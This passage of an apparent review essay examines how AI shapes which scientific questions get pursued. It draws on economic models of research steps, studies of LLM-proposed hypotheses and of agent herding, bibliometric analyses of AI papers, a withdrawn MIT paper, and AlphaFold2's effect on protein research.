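where η is the general cost of research and erf⁻¹, the inverse error function, converts a probability into the width of range she must search. She weighs this against ρ times the value of the discovery. Carnehl and Schneider prove that she takes a step of between 2*q* and 3*q*, and that the step is shorter and more likely to fail when research is more expensive. Each step leaves a gap too small to be worth going back to, so knowledge grows like a ladder with rungs a little too close together.

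A funder can sometimes do better with a "moonshot", which pays one researcher to aim well past 3*q*. A jump of 6*q* is initially worth only 1.15*q*, compared with 1.5*q* for a step of 3*q*. But the next researcher can then answer the question in the middle, which is easier than any step past the last known answer because she has a known answer on each side. This leaves two gaps of 3*q*, worth 3*q* together, while two ordinary steps of 2.5*q* would have been worth 2.92*q*.

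Moonshots pay off only if the funder is patient and research is moderately expensive. When research costs nothing, scientists already choose questions at the ideal distance from existing knowledge. When it is very expensive, the researcher who follows a moonshot will probably fail to fill the gap it leaves. Carnehl and Schneider also warn against "marsshots", discoveries so remote that nobody can build on them.

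### When AI makes questions bolder, and when it doesn't

In this model, if AI made every search easier, researchers would take longer steps and fail less often, though they would still stop short of 3*q*. But few tools help equally everywhere. In an early version of *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, the economist Joshua Gans found that AI that makes research easier inside established areas encourages scientists to fill in those areas, creating separate pockets of detailed knowledge.

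The revised version, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), leaves out that kind of AI and focuses on AI used by people who apply research, such as doctors. Gans assumes that this AI can perfectly answer any question between two known answers that are no more than a distance *X*_A apart. If a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg are known, AI can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Because AI removes the remaining uncertainty, a discovery within range of existing knowledge is worth *d* instead of *d* − *d*²/6*q*.

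Scientists in the model respond to AI in one of three ways, depending on its range. When research costs almost nothing, a scientist without AI would step 3*q* and produce 1.5*q* of value. In that case, she ignores an AI whose range is below 1.5*q*. If the range is between 1.5*q* and 3*q*, she shortens her step to match it, which Gans calls "working to the AI". With a range of 2*q*, for example, she steps 2*q* instead of 3*q*, and the discovery is worth 2*q* instead of 1.5*q*. She goes further than she would have alone only if the range exceeds 3*q*.

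A less ambitious question can thus be more useful, and Gans treats the shorter step as an efficiency gain. But when AI has intermediate range, scientists shorten their steps even though a patient planner would still want them to go further, because a bigger gap leaves more for later researchers to do. With better AI, the planner and the scientists choose the same distance.

Gans writes that scientists pull back like this only if research costs are low enough, but his assumptions imply that some would do so however high those costs are. If an AI's range exactly equals the step a scientist would have taken anyway, it makes that step more valuable and no harder, so she gains by using it. She would still gain if the range were a little shorter and she had to shorten her step to fit. The middle case is therefore more common than Gans's account suggests.

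Two of Gans's assumptions affect how far we can trust the optimistic half of his result. First, scientists in his model earn rewards in proportion to everything people can do with a discovery, including the questions it allows AI to answer. Under the priority rule, somebody else may get the credit for those answers. Second, he assumes that AI can fill gaps in knowledge but never expand it. That looked reasonable in 2025, but the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI's agents produced in 2026 is hard to describe as filling a gap. If AI can also expand knowledge in mathematics, his model covers only part of what AI does there.

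### Which of AI's ideas scientists take up

Both models assume that scientists think of the questions. Now that AI also proposes them, the range of questions science covers depends on what AI suggests and which suggestions people pursue. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used an LLM to extract the puzzle and background from each. After removing passages that gave away the authors' hypotheses, they asked 26 LLMs to propose hypotheses for the same puzzles. Each participating author rated five proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who responded, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

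Ordinary chat models gave very similar hypotheses for the same paper, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, produced hypotheses about as varied as those of human authors.

Null hypotheses predict that one thing has no effect on another. Human authors proposed them in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and the models all did so much less often. In 90.6 per cent of cases where human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper did not close the gap, and neither did web search. Bao and colleagues suspect the cause is that the models learned from a literature in which scientists leave failed results unpublished. The human authors may also have had preliminary results that the models lacked, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

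Unpublished null results could make crowding worse. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, failures are not made public, so the next researcher searches in the same place and fails as well. Gans calls this assumption "rather extreme" and drops it. But if AI learns from published successes and gives thousands of scientists the same confident suggestion, several laboratories could well pursue the same failing idea. Bao and colleagues recommend giving future models records of failed experiments and replications, which would also help human readers.

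Scientists' own preferences narrowed the range of ideas further. In deciding whether they wanted to pursue a hypothesis, they gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, though they rated these as less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI's ideas, even though they rated them no worse.

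This suggests that science can narrow even when the suggestions are varied, because people pick the safe ones. It fits the shift towards safer questions that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues. It also fits the signs of narrowing that Bao and colleagues found in abstracts published since late 2022, though they can't tie these directly to AI use.

The ratings are limited because the scientists knew that the ideas came from AI and could say they would pursue an idea without committing to it. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind the current frontier and had one attempt each, with no back-and-forth. Newer reasoning models may propose better ideas, but they won't necessarily change the scientists' preference for probable and familiar ones.

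### Agents that choose for themselves

Research agents make more of these decisions themselves, though people still usually set the area. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives the example of The AI Scientist, which works within a subfield of machine learning that its user specifies. The paper also describes a system that received only a broad area, then chose its own questions, ran the experiments on a laptop and wrote five papers.

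The instructions for choosing a question steer the agents away from three kinds of failure that the developers had seen. One is a question "with no public ground truth", meaning no openly available data to check the answer against. This rule makes sense for a system that has to check its own work, but it excludes most questions that need new measurements, so an agent following it would always choose problem A.

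AI agents may also follow one another's choices. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked which they would read in full. Half of the agents chose independently, while the other half saw how many earlier agents in their group had picked each paper.

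The independent agents chose 17.3 papers each on average and covered 90 papers between them. Those that saw the counts chose 14.3 each and covered 73. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave some papers a head start of five fake selections. Later agents chose 60 per cent of these papers and 14 per cent of the others, a gap that quality can't explain because the head starts were assigned at random.

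Choosing a reading list is very different from choosing a research programme, and these agents gave up nothing by adding a paper. In the independent half, 500 agents with no information about each other still ignored 24 of the 114 papers. They were copies of one model and judged the papers in much the same way, like Kitcher's chemists all choosing the X-rays. So a laboratory that runs a hundred copies of an agent should not expect a hundred independent views on what matters.

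Hiding popularity counts is an easy first fix, but giving the agents different jobs may work better. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled scientists exploring an unknown landscape of approaches. "Mavericks", who avoid what others have tried, made "followers" more productive, and a mixture of the two was ideal in many fields. Someone running a group of agents could tell some of them to avoid whatever the others are working on. None of these studies tested whether that yields better research.

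Agents also tend to be poor judges of their own ideas. When Bao and colleagues asked LLMs to rate hypotheses on a nine-point scale, DeepSeek R1 gave AI-written ones 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this difference. A model trained on those ratings did better, picking the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69 per cent of the time. But it learned what scientists like now, including their taste for the familiar, so a group of agents that used it to filter hypotheses might become no more adventurous.

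### What a researcher or a funder can do

A researcher can move to a question with little data. In the four-laboratory example with AI, a laboratory that would be the fourth on A expects 2.50 there and 3.00 alone on B. The move makes sense only if B is empty, because the second laboratory on B would expect 2.25, less than it would as the third on A. The laboratory also needs at least about a 42 per cent chance of success on B. Data are often scarce because the question is very hard or because few people need the answer. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract has a particularly good reason not to move.

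She could also produce the missing data. If a new instrument or survey raised the success rate on B to 0.9 as well, the laboratories would still settle at three and one, but the total would rise from 12.99 to 15.39 and the loss from crowding would fall to 0.45. In Gans's model, one measurement in the middle of a gap up to twice the AI's range lets the AI answer every question in that gap. The main drawbacks are that a new measurement can take years to develop, during which she publishes little, and that once she shares her data, rivals with better AI may find the results in it before she does. Departments that want new measurements will have to reward them separately from the papers that follow.

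The obvious way for a funder to encourage work on remote problems is to reserve a budget for it, and Carnehl and Schneider's model supports this. In their model, when opportunities to intervene are rare and research is likely to succeed, the funder should pay for follow-up work that connects an earlier successful moonshot to existing knowledge before paying for a new one. The reserved budget should therefore cover this follow-up work, even though it looks less exciting.

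One argument against the fund is that AI may remove the need for it. In *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, Gans (2026) studied a two-period version of the model in which research costs nothing, and found that an ideal planner would never jump ahead and then return to fill the gap. So the cheaper AI makes research, the weaker the case for moonshots. His 2025 paper gives funders conflicting advice. He argues there that once AI is good enough, scientists already choose sufficiently ambitious questions, so funders should make success likelier by spending on better equipment, larger teams and longer timelines. He also argues that AI makes moonshots more valuable, because one later discovery can bring the whole gap within AI's range. Which advice applies depends on how far AI can reach in a particular field, which funders cannot measure directly.

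The fund also pays for some work that would have happened anyway. To get two laboratories to work on B in the example with AI, it must make B worth about 1.08 more to each of them. The funder can't tell which one would have chosen B without the extra money, so it pays both, about 2.17 in total, for a gain to science of 1.41. Without AI, it would pay 1.33 for a gain of 0.25. The money isn't lost if the laboratories spend it on research. Reserved funds therefore seem to be better value where AI helps with the popular problem and not with the neglected one.

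## Checking the predictions against publication records

Publication records list who published what, with whom and on which topic, and who cited it, so they should show whether AI saves researchers time and draws them towards questions with plenty of data. It is hard, though, to separate AI's effect from differences that already existed between researchers who use it and those who don't.

The largest attempt is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used 41.3 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, covering biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods rather than apply existing ones.

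### Finding the papers that used AI

Hao and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that is good at sorting text, to identify AI research among 41.3 million papers from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, with a random 1 per cent of the remaining papers as counterexamples. They then trained it again on papers from other journals and conferences where the first version had classified more than 80 per cent of papers as AI research. The final version flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

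To check it, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers, with three experts on each paper. They agreed almost perfectly. Taking the majority view as correct, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged papers that use AI, and recall is the share of AI papers that the model finds. If the two are equal, an F1 of 0.875 means the model misses one in eight AI papers and one in eight of its flags is wrong. For example, it wrongly flagged a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty, which had nothing to do with deep learning.

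A random set of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that used AI, so the experts' set presumably had a higher proportion. False positives are a bigger problem among all 41.3 million papers. If the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the papers that didn't use AI, about 41,000 of the papers it flagged, or 13 per cent, would be mistakes. But random errors like these would make the two groups look more alike, so they can't explain the large gaps that Hao and colleagues found.

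### Whether AI users would have done well anyway

Hao and colleagues classed anyone who had ever published an AI paper as an AI user. On average, these scientists published 3.02 times as many papers a year as the others and received 4.84 times as many citations.

Part of this gap would exist even if AI had no effect, because people who publish more papers have more chances to publish one that uses AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all scientists write 2 papers in their careers and half write 20, and that every paper has a 1 per cent chance of using AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper would then average about 18 papers, and the rest about 10.

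Ambitious researchers may also be quicker to try new methods, and well-funded ones can more easily afford them. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) covers the 58,746 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded in 2025. AI projects made up 15.9 per cent of them and received $675,129 on average, 13.4 per cent more than the others. Some of the apparent benefit of AI could come from this extra funding.

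To deal with selection, Hao and colleagues matched scientists on their early careers. They compared 11,019 scientists who first published an AI paper in their third year with 1,926 who never published one but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24.45 per cent more citations a year. When Hao and colleagues matched on the number of papers instead, the AI users were publishing 9.61 per cent more. Matching therefore reduces the AI users' advantage from 4.84 to about 1.24 times as many citations, and from 3.02 to 1.10 times as many papers. Scientists who took up AI in their fifth year showed the same pattern.

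Hao and colleagues conclude from this that AI itself contributes to the advantage, though they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Two scientists with equal citations in year three may still differ in ambition, supervisor or funding. One may have just joined a strong computational laboratory, which would explain both the AI paper and the later success. The matched figures are much better estimates than the headline ones, but they may still be too high.

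The citation gains were also uneven. AI papers received 98.7 per cent more citations a year than other papers on average, but much of that difference came from the most cited papers. The citation count needed to reach the top 1 per cent was 152 per cent higher for AI papers, while the share of papers with fewer than three citations a year was only 2.49 per cent lower. A researcher who adds machine learning to an ordinary project should not expect to double its citations.

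Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, used a different measure of AI. They checked whether each of 12.8 million papers outside computer science cited any AI research. After they allowed for year, field, team size, number of references and the first author's record, papers that did so received about 6.5 per cent more citations over five years. It is unsurprising that this gap is smaller than Hao and colleagues', because a paper can cite AI research without using AI. Both studies point to a modest benefit once the comparison is fairer.

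### Who gains, and how soon they lead

Tan and colleagues also found that, with the share of AI references held constant, papers citing any AI work received about 2 per cent fewer citations if the first author was in their first five years of publishing, and about 1 per cent more if the first author had been publishing for over 17 years. Early-career authors gained slightly more than senior ones from relying heavily on AI. By these estimates, the early-career shortfall disappears when about two references in fifty are to AI papers. Tan and colleagues suggest that a famous scientist can attract attention just by engaging with AI, while a newcomer has to show real skill. That is plausible, and it would be a mild case of the Matthew effect, but the differences are tiny.

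The study also concludes that universities of middling strength in AI gain most. They do gain most in the share of AI references, but their lead over the top group is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For citing AI at all, the gain rises steadily with the university's strength, from 0.3 per cent in the weakest quarter of the sample to 4.8 per cent in the strongest. The study is therefore weak evidence that middling universities will gain more from AI than leading ones.

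The claim that AI speeds up careers has weaker support. Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as its leader, as is the custom in most natural sciences, and measure how long scientists take to become a leader. They assume that the share still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which gives an average wait of 1/λ + 1 years. The average wait is 7.33 years for AI users (λ = 0.158) and 8.70 years for others (λ = 0.130), a difference of 1.37 years.

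But the analysis excluded everyone who was still publishing after 2022, because those careers had no known ending, so all 2.28 million scientists in it had stopped publishing. Someone who started in 2014 and had stopped by the end of 2022 can only have become a leader within eight years, whereas someone who started in 1985 had decades. AI papers were rare until recently, so AI users probably started later on average, and the exclusion alone would make them appear to become leaders faster. Changing how many years without publishing count as leaving didn't alter the result, but that doesn't solve this problem. A fairer analysis would compare people who started in the same year and include those who are still working.

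AI users were also 13.64 per cent more likely to become leaders, but the evidence for this is weak by the usual standards. Hao and colleagues report only that *p* was below 0.2 in four of the six fields. AI users left research less often too, but this advantage was much smaller for women, Black researchers and scientists in Africa and South America. Hao and colleagues inferred gender and ethnicity from names, which is a crude method.

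### Whether teams get smaller

AI papers had 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a paper. AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31 per cent fewer than the 2.89 on other papers, and 3.58 established scientists, compared with 4.01.

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones, and linked them to budgets, teams and later publications. Projects that used AI had larger teams, spent more of their budgets on people and took on a wider range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better in the short run, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

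Both findings can be true, because a grant proposal covers everyone a project will pay, and one project can produce several papers with a few authors each. Fourie (2026) points out in *AI and the Research Team* that AI lets a laboratory take on more work but also does some of the work that researchers used to do. A drop in junior authors per paper therefore doesn't mean fewer junior jobs. If a laboratory has 31 per cent fewer junior authors per paper but publishes 45 per cent more papers, it has as many junior places on papers as before.

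Hosseinioun and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, which organisations had to reorganise around before they became more productive. Their evidence is consistent with reorganisation, but only later data can show whether the efficiency gains follow. Large teams may also simply be more likely to propose AI projects. Still, proposals are better evidence than papers in one respect, because they include projects that never led to a publication. A department planning its staffing should allow for larger teams, at least for the first few years of a project.

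### Whether AI narrows science

To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used a model called SPECTER 2.0, which turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. We can think of the list as a position in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They calculated the centre **c** of a set of *n* papers, which is the average of their positions **p**ᵢ, and then what they call its knowledge extent:

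KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖, taken over all *n* papers

The extent of a set of papers is the distance from its centre to the paper farthest from it. Researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, compared their extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. Across science, the AI papers' median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

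Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the 4.63 per cent figure refers to a distance and doesn't mean that this share of topics has disappeared. A single outlying paper determines the distance, though a second measure that uses the whole spread of papers also showed AI research to be more concentrated. The result held when they measured distance differently and when they compared topics with similar amounts of data, funding or past impact.

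None of those checks accounts for AI papers sharing a method. Two papers that both mention neural networks may sit closer together for that reason, even if one is about skin cancer and the other about asteroids. Papers that all used electron microscopes would probably look narrower than a random selection too. Repeating the calculation for another widely used technique would help.

A bigger gap in the argument is that Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Science narrows if AI papers replace work on neglected questions, but no question gets less work if researchers publish AI papers in addition to their other work.

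Hao and colleagues found that AI's share of papers tended to be higher in topics with more data, which they judged by how often papers used words such as "data" and "dataset". The correlation was 0.24 in the machine-learning era, 0.36 in the deep-learning era and 0.43 since 2023. The correlations with funding and past impact were below 0.1. The crowding model would predict this pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone left a data-poor topic to work on a data-rich one. A subfield's breadth had almost no correlation with how often its papers were cited, so they didn't find that narrow subfields do worse.

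Their other sign of narrowing is that papers building on the same AI paper cite one another less. If *n* papers cite an original and *k* pairs of them are linked by a citation, engagement is

EG = 2*k* / *n*(*n* − 1)

If ten papers cite the same work, they make 45 possible pairs, so nine citations between them would give a score of 20 per cent. Scores were 22 per cent lower for AI papers than for others. Hao and colleagues compare the result to a "lonely crowd", in which people gather round the same popular work without talking to each other. A more innocent explanation is that AI papers are cited across a wider range of topics. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover 3.46 per cent more ground, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same algorithm have little reason to cite each other. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the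 number of citing papers, and AI papers attract more citations, so the comparison is only fair between papers with similar citation counts.

Other researchers have found that AI papers are unusually original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compares 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, excluding papers that only discussed it. Its first measure of novelty identifies papers that cite combinations of journals rarely cited together. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field on this measure. The second identifies papers that introduce a new phrase that later authors take up. AI papers were only 5 points ahead on that measure, and they were slightly behind before the researchers adjusted for field, year and other differences.

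The kind of novelty varied with how researchers used AI. When they applied an existing model to their own subject, their papers were 19.1 points more likely to score highly for unusual combinations but only 2.3 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. When they modified a model to suit their problem, the figures were 12.0 and 10.2. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the unusual combinations may be largely mechanical, because a cell biologist who uses image-recognition software has to cite both biology and computer science.

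This explains how both studies can be right. A thousand papers combining machine learning with biology may all look unusual next to traditional biology, yet closely resemble one another. A journal editor should therefore not take an odd mixture of references in an AI paper as proof of a new idea.

### Old AI and new AI

Most of the AI in these studies is older than ChatGPT. Common methods in the papers Hao and colleagues analysed include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise images. Because pooling 45 years of papers might hide a change since LLMs arrived, they repeated the analysis on the 4.8 million papers published from 2023 onwards. Again, AI papers received more citations and covered a narrower range of topics, and there was less engagement among the papers citing them. Too little time had passed to repeat the career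 analysis, so the 1.37-year figure doesn't cover scientists who are starting out with LLMs today.

A 2024 paper whose abstract mentions AI may still rely on an image classifier from 2016. AI use that the abstract leaves out is a more serious problem. Researchers name a neural network that analysed their scans, but rarely say in the abstract that a chatbot fixed their code or drafted the introduction. Daily use is now so common that the "non-AI" papers of recent years must include many whose authors relied heavily on AI. The studies by Ding and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues also miss this unreported use.

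These studies cover AI as a research method, so they can't test Duede and colleagues' prediction that faster writing will lead to more papers that are less complete. Testing that requires detecting LLM use in the text itself, as Kusumegi and colleagues did for preprints in 2025. One early result from this kind of work supports the worry about narrowing. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), a team at Northwestern University analysed 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 awards from the NIH and the US National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. LLM use rose sharply from 2023, and the proposals that used LLMs tended to be less original and closer to earlier projects.

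### A result nobody could check

Random assignment would settle most of these doubts, and in late 2024 one paper seemed to provide it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that gave its materials scientists an AI tool in randomly ordered waves. He reported that the 1,018 scientists discovered 44 per cent more materials with the tool. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

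The paper also had unusually fine detail on how the scientists spent their time. Generating ideas supposedly fell from 39 per cent of their research hours to less than 16, while judging the AI's suggestions rose from 23 per cent to 40 and experiments from 37 to 44. The bottleneck models predict exactly this kind of shift.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of Toner-Rodgers's paper, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had not named the company, and outsiders could not examine the company's records. The paper's figures are no longer usable as evidence, even where reviews written before the announcement cite them.

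The design looked much stronger than Hao and colleagues', and the results agreed with what many economists already believed, which probably made people less suspicious. Hao and colleagues' comparisons have real weaknesses, but they used public data and released their code, so anyone who doubts the 1.37-year figure can rerun the analysis with different rules.

### Reading the next study

A dean or funder who meets a new claim that AI helps or harms science could ask:

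1. Who counts as an AI user? If one AI paper in a whole career is enough, productive people will be overrepresented.
2. Are the groups alike in field, starting year and record before they took up AI? Look for the matched figure, which may be far smaller than the one in the press release.
3. Who is missing? Rejected proposals, abandoned projects and scientists who are still working can all change the answer.
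4. Which AI is it, and from what years? A finding about image recognition in 2017 may not apply to agents in 2026.
5. What would the detector miss? Titles and abstracts reveal little about AI that helps with writing and coding.
6. What does the outcome literally measure? An extent is not a number of topics, and a rare combination of references is not necessarily a new idea.
7. Do the summary and the tables agree? Ding and colleagues' abstract says that AI papers are 5.5 to 10.2 points more likely to be highly creative, but the results give 4.8 to 11.6.
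8. Can someone outside the team check the data? If the data are confidential, wait until a second team with access has confirmed the result before changing a policy because of it.

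## Checking the predictions against the release of AlphaFold

Most AI tools spread gradually and help with many tasks at once, so it is hard to say when a field began using them or for what. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in November 2020, is an exception because it does one well-defined task and its success surprised scientists working on the same problem. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and about 365,000 predicted protein structures for free, and a year later it added predictions for almost every known protein, more than 200 million in all. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, chose AlphaFold2 as a test case for these reasons, and because researchers have had several years to respond to it.

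### What AlphaFold2 does and doesn't replace

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Biologists can read their order cheaply from DNA, but the shape into which the chain folds is expensive to determine. Teams can fire X-rays at crystals of the protein, or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope (cryo-EM). Either way, solving a structure takes months or years and costs about $100,000, and most attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026) note in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, deposited finished structures in the Protein Data Bank for fewer than 3 per cent of its chosen proteins. Before AlphaFold2, biologists had solved the structures of less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

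Since 1994, a contest called CASP has compared predicted protein shapes with unpublished experimental ones. The judges treat a score of 90 out of 100 as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, the winners rarely averaged above 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score, and a score above 70 usually means that the protein's backbone is in the right place there.

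If a tool like AlphaFold frees up researchers' time, Duede and colleagues would expect more papers, and possibly less thorough ones. If laboratory work is the bottleneck, output should barely change. The crowding example predicts that researchers will rush towards proteins that AI handles well.

### Experimental work carried on

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 depositions between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. Teams deposited structures at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, and the structures continued to appear in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* about as often. For over 60 per cent of the latest depositions, teams had collected the data after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects. They also didn't move to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the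 proteins they solved fell by one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten.

Researchers used the predictions mainly as templates. X-ray data lack some of the information needed to rebuild a protein's shape, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before 2021, someone had to have solved that structure first. Among proteins with no solved relative, the share of X-ray structures that used the method rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, among structures without a close relative for which a starting template was reported, more than half used an AlphaFold template.

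This fits the bottleneck models better than the others. AlphaFold2 speeds up the last step of the experiment but doesn't help with growing crystals. Experiments are also still needed where its predictions are wrong or incomplete. Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experiments and found that roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default state, while a biologist may need its shape when a drug is attached. Berkeley Lab, whose scientists took part in the comparison, calls the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

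Hill and Stein also suggest that structural biologists may simply prefer to carry on with experiments they spent years learning to do, and many have tenure. Their continued success in leading journals is some evidence against this, but the referees are often structural biologists too. We therefore can't tell from deposition counts alone whether output is flat because experiments are as valuable as before or because the field is slow to change.

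### More research on proteins that had no structure

Many biologists never solve protein structures themselves but need them to work out what a protein does. One laboratory studying how zebrafish sperm and eggs fuse had found a protein on the egg but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2's prediction for another protein, whose structure hadn't been solved, helped the team to guess that three sperm proteins act together, and the team then confirmed this by experiment.

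To see whether this was typical, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins that expert curators have linked to the papers about them. About 8 per cent already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold2 told biologists little new about those. The other 92 per cent got a structure for the first time. Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. Solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so they compared growth rates instead of numbers:

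effect = (unsolved after / unsolved before) ÷ (solved after / solved before) − 1

Before 2021, research on proteins with unsolved structures grew at a similar rate to research on those with solved structures. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to solved ones, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. These counts leave out papers that report structures. As an example of the calculation, if papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 132 while papers on solved ones rose from 100 to 110, the relative increase would be 1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 20 per cent.

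Unsolved proteins attract few papers each but are far more numerous than solved ones, so each group accounts for very roughly half of the papers. A 22 per cent rise in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones would therefore take the unsolved proteins' share only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

It is also hard to be sure that AlphaFold2 caused the whole 35 per cent rise. If the rise came entirely from extra papers on unsolved proteins, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on them would not otherwise exist. Yet only about 2 per cent of protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Papers on unsolved proteins were about 50 per cent more likely to cite one than papers on solved proteins, which points to AlphaFold2, but their citation rate was still far below a quarter. Either most biologists who look up a prediction don't cite it, as Hill and Stein suspect, or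 something else also drew attention to these proteins.

A further check supports the direction of the effect but not its size. DeepMind published no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids. Among unsolved proteins near that cutoff, research grew much faster on those with a prediction than on those without, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from 2 to 200 times.

### No change yet in early drug research

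Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so drug discovery starts with testing which small molecules bind to a promising protein. Hill and Stein found no significant shift in published tests towards proteins with previously unsolved structures in the three years after the release. The estimates are imprecise, because only 1 per cent of the proteins had any such tests, and companies keep many results private.

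A drug company can't tell from a protein's structure whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Biologists first have to find out what the protein does in the disease, often through years of work on cells and animals. That work may now be under way, since the number of papers linking unsolved proteins to disease rose sharply in 2024. Even so, Hill said in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) that automating any single task would not meaningfully affect the rate of drug discovery, because there are so many other bottlenecks.

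### More work on familiar proteins

Mohnen and Gans asked a different question of the same archive: did the release send experimenters towards proteins that nobody had solved, or back to familiar ones? They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. Almost all of them got a prediction, so there was no untouched group to compare with. Instead they measured coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70, and estimated

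log(expected depositions) = protein effect + year effect + β × coverage × (1 after 2021, 0 before) + controls

The controls let proteins follow different trends after 2021 according to characteristics such as length, family size and earlier research. The headline result is that total depositions rose by 41 per cent for a fully covered protein relative to one with no coverage (β is about 0.34, and the rise is e^0.34 − 1). On the same comparison, follow-up depositions on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 per cent. Few proteins have no coverage at all, so it is more realistic to compare the best-covered quarter with the worst-covered quarter. The relative rises were then 14 per cent for total depositions and 21 per cent for follow-up depositions.

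Mohnen and Gans estimate that first depositions, on proteins that had never had a structure, fell by 31 per cent. They also found a fall when they reran the analysis as if AlphaFold2 had come out in 2016, so part of the decline had begun before the release, as experimenters ran out of easy targets. The first depositions that still happened tended to be on close relatives of solved proteins.

Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern by two opposing effects. A good prediction makes a protein's first experimental structure less valuable, because it already supplies much of the same information. It also makes studying how a known protein moves or what binds to it easier, since the experimenter no longer has to work out the basic shape. In line with this, depositions showing a new conformation, another shape the same protein can take, rose by 41 per cent. Depositions of the first structure from any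 family of related proteins fell by 49 per cent, and those of novel folds, shapes unlike anything in the archive, fell by 62 per cent.

### Thinner training data for later AI

AlphaFold2 learned from about 170,000 experimental structures. Its successors will learn from whatever experimenters deposit now, so the experiments they choose affect how good future AI will be. Experimenters get almost no reward for this effect, so it is an externality, meaning an effect on others that the person deciding doesn't take into account.

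Suppose a structure is worth τ as training data for later systems, and the laboratory or its funder receives a share θ of that value. The laboratory then undervalues the experiment by

(1 − θ) × τ

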